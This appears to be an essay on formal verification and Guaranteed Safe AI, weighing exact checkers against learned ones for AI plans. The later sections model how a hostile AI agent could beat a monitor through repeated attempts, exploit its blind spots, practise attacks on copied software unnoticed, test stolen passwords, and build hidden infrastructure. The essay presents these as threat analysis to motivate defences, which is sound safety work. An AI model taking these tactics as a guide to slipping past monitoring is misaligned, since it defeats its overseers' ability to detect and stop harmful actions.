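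Much of the disagreement is about which systems to verify. Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson that engineers can design software and hardware so that their safety is provable. An untrusted AI could then supply programs along with proofs for a trusted checker to verify, as in proof-carrying code. Another commenter agreed that this could prevent many security faults within a program, but saw no way to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, even if everything it sends looks harmless.

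Exact checks already work for some software. The Lean website's June 2026 slides describe a tool that protects people's privacy by adding carefully chosen random noise to data. The tool is backed by over 12,000 lines of Lean proof, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. For one kind of noise, it is more than twice as fast as a widely used alternative. Microsoft is also using Lean to verify its main cryptographic library. Yet Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still too expensive for most commercial software, although language models can speed up the work. *VeriBench* (2026), a test of AI-written verified code, found that stating the right theorem was at least as big an obstacle as proving it.

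It may also be possible to turn some of what a model has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, describes an automated method that produced a Python program from a network trained to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. A user can run the program instead of the network, so it no longer matters how the network behaves on numbers outside its training data. This was a toy example, and nobody has done the same for a model's general ability to plan.

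For most plans in the open world, developers can check some parts exactly but not others. In a plan to restore electricity after a storm, a program could confirm that no power line carries more than its limit, but not that repair crews will arrive on time. The National Research Council's report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends stating explicitly what each claim of dependability covers, since no system is dependable in every respect. The people in charge could then look more closely at the parts without a guarantee, or choose a plan they can stop if something goes wrong.

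Where no exact checker exists, using a learned one loses no soundness, and waiting for a better check can itself cause harm. The argument against learned checks is strongest when a developer removes an available exact checker, or when people can safely postpone a new plan until they understand it better.

### What an overseer needs and what an agent needs

The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to trust an AI system with critical plans. It is a weaker reason to feel safe from AI systems that try to cause harm. Their plans would often be new, and they would have no exact checker for them either, but they may need only one plan to work, so they can be less reliable than an overseer that has to stop every dangerous plan.

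Suppose each of an agent's attempts to break into a computer system has an independent 10% chance of success. The agent would be unsuitable for any job that needs reliability, but with 20 attempts it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Suppose also that a monitor catches 99% of harmful attempts. If an agent makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is 63%. The risk could be higher if the monitor has a consistent blind spot that the agent can exploit.

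An agent can also check a plan by trying it. For example, it can learn whether a stolen password works by using it, even if it could not have predicted the result. It might also practise an attack on its own copy of the target's software, where failures would not alert anyone. It could then get accurate feedback and retry as often as its resources allowed, without any proof that the attack would work.

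Irreversible steps take away these advantages. An agent that openly attacks its operators may not get another chance, because they could shut it down after the first failure. Practice on a copy also helps less when success depends on the reactions of many people. The effect on a long plan can be large. If a plan has ten steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds only about 11% of the time when no step can be retried.

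| Retries allowed | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| One attempt at every step | 11% |
| Three attempts at seven steps, one at the other three | 48% |
| Three attempts at every step | 92% |

Irreversible steps therefore make some harmful plans much less likely to succeed, especially plans with many steps that must each work on the first try, but such plans are still not safe to ignore. Even the 11% chance in the table would be far too high if success meant a catastrophe. An agent might also act on poor odds because it overestimates them or has little to lose, and several AI systems might each make one attempt. If a single attempt succeeds, the overseer may have no way to undo the harm.

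The same difference affects one argument for Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that many of the most worrying scenarios assume an AI system that can carry out complicated plans with high reliability. They argue that if an AI can predict the world that well, it should be possible to build world models accurate enough to check its plans. But an agent that can retry after failing might be dangerous without being highly reliable. Its knowledge might also remain in its weights, where nobody can audit it. And an agent needs to predict only the events its plan depends on, while a safety proof has to cover everything the plan might cause.

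Retries are also why exact checks are so useful for defence. If engineers prove that no input can make a program reveal a secret key, an agent cannot get the key by trying more inputs, unless the hardware behaves differently from the model in the proof. Omohundro wants to protect software, cryptography and hardware this way before more capable AI systems can attack them. Another commenter replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden location, where these protections would not apply. Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem and expected the greatest risk to come before the protections were in place everywhere.
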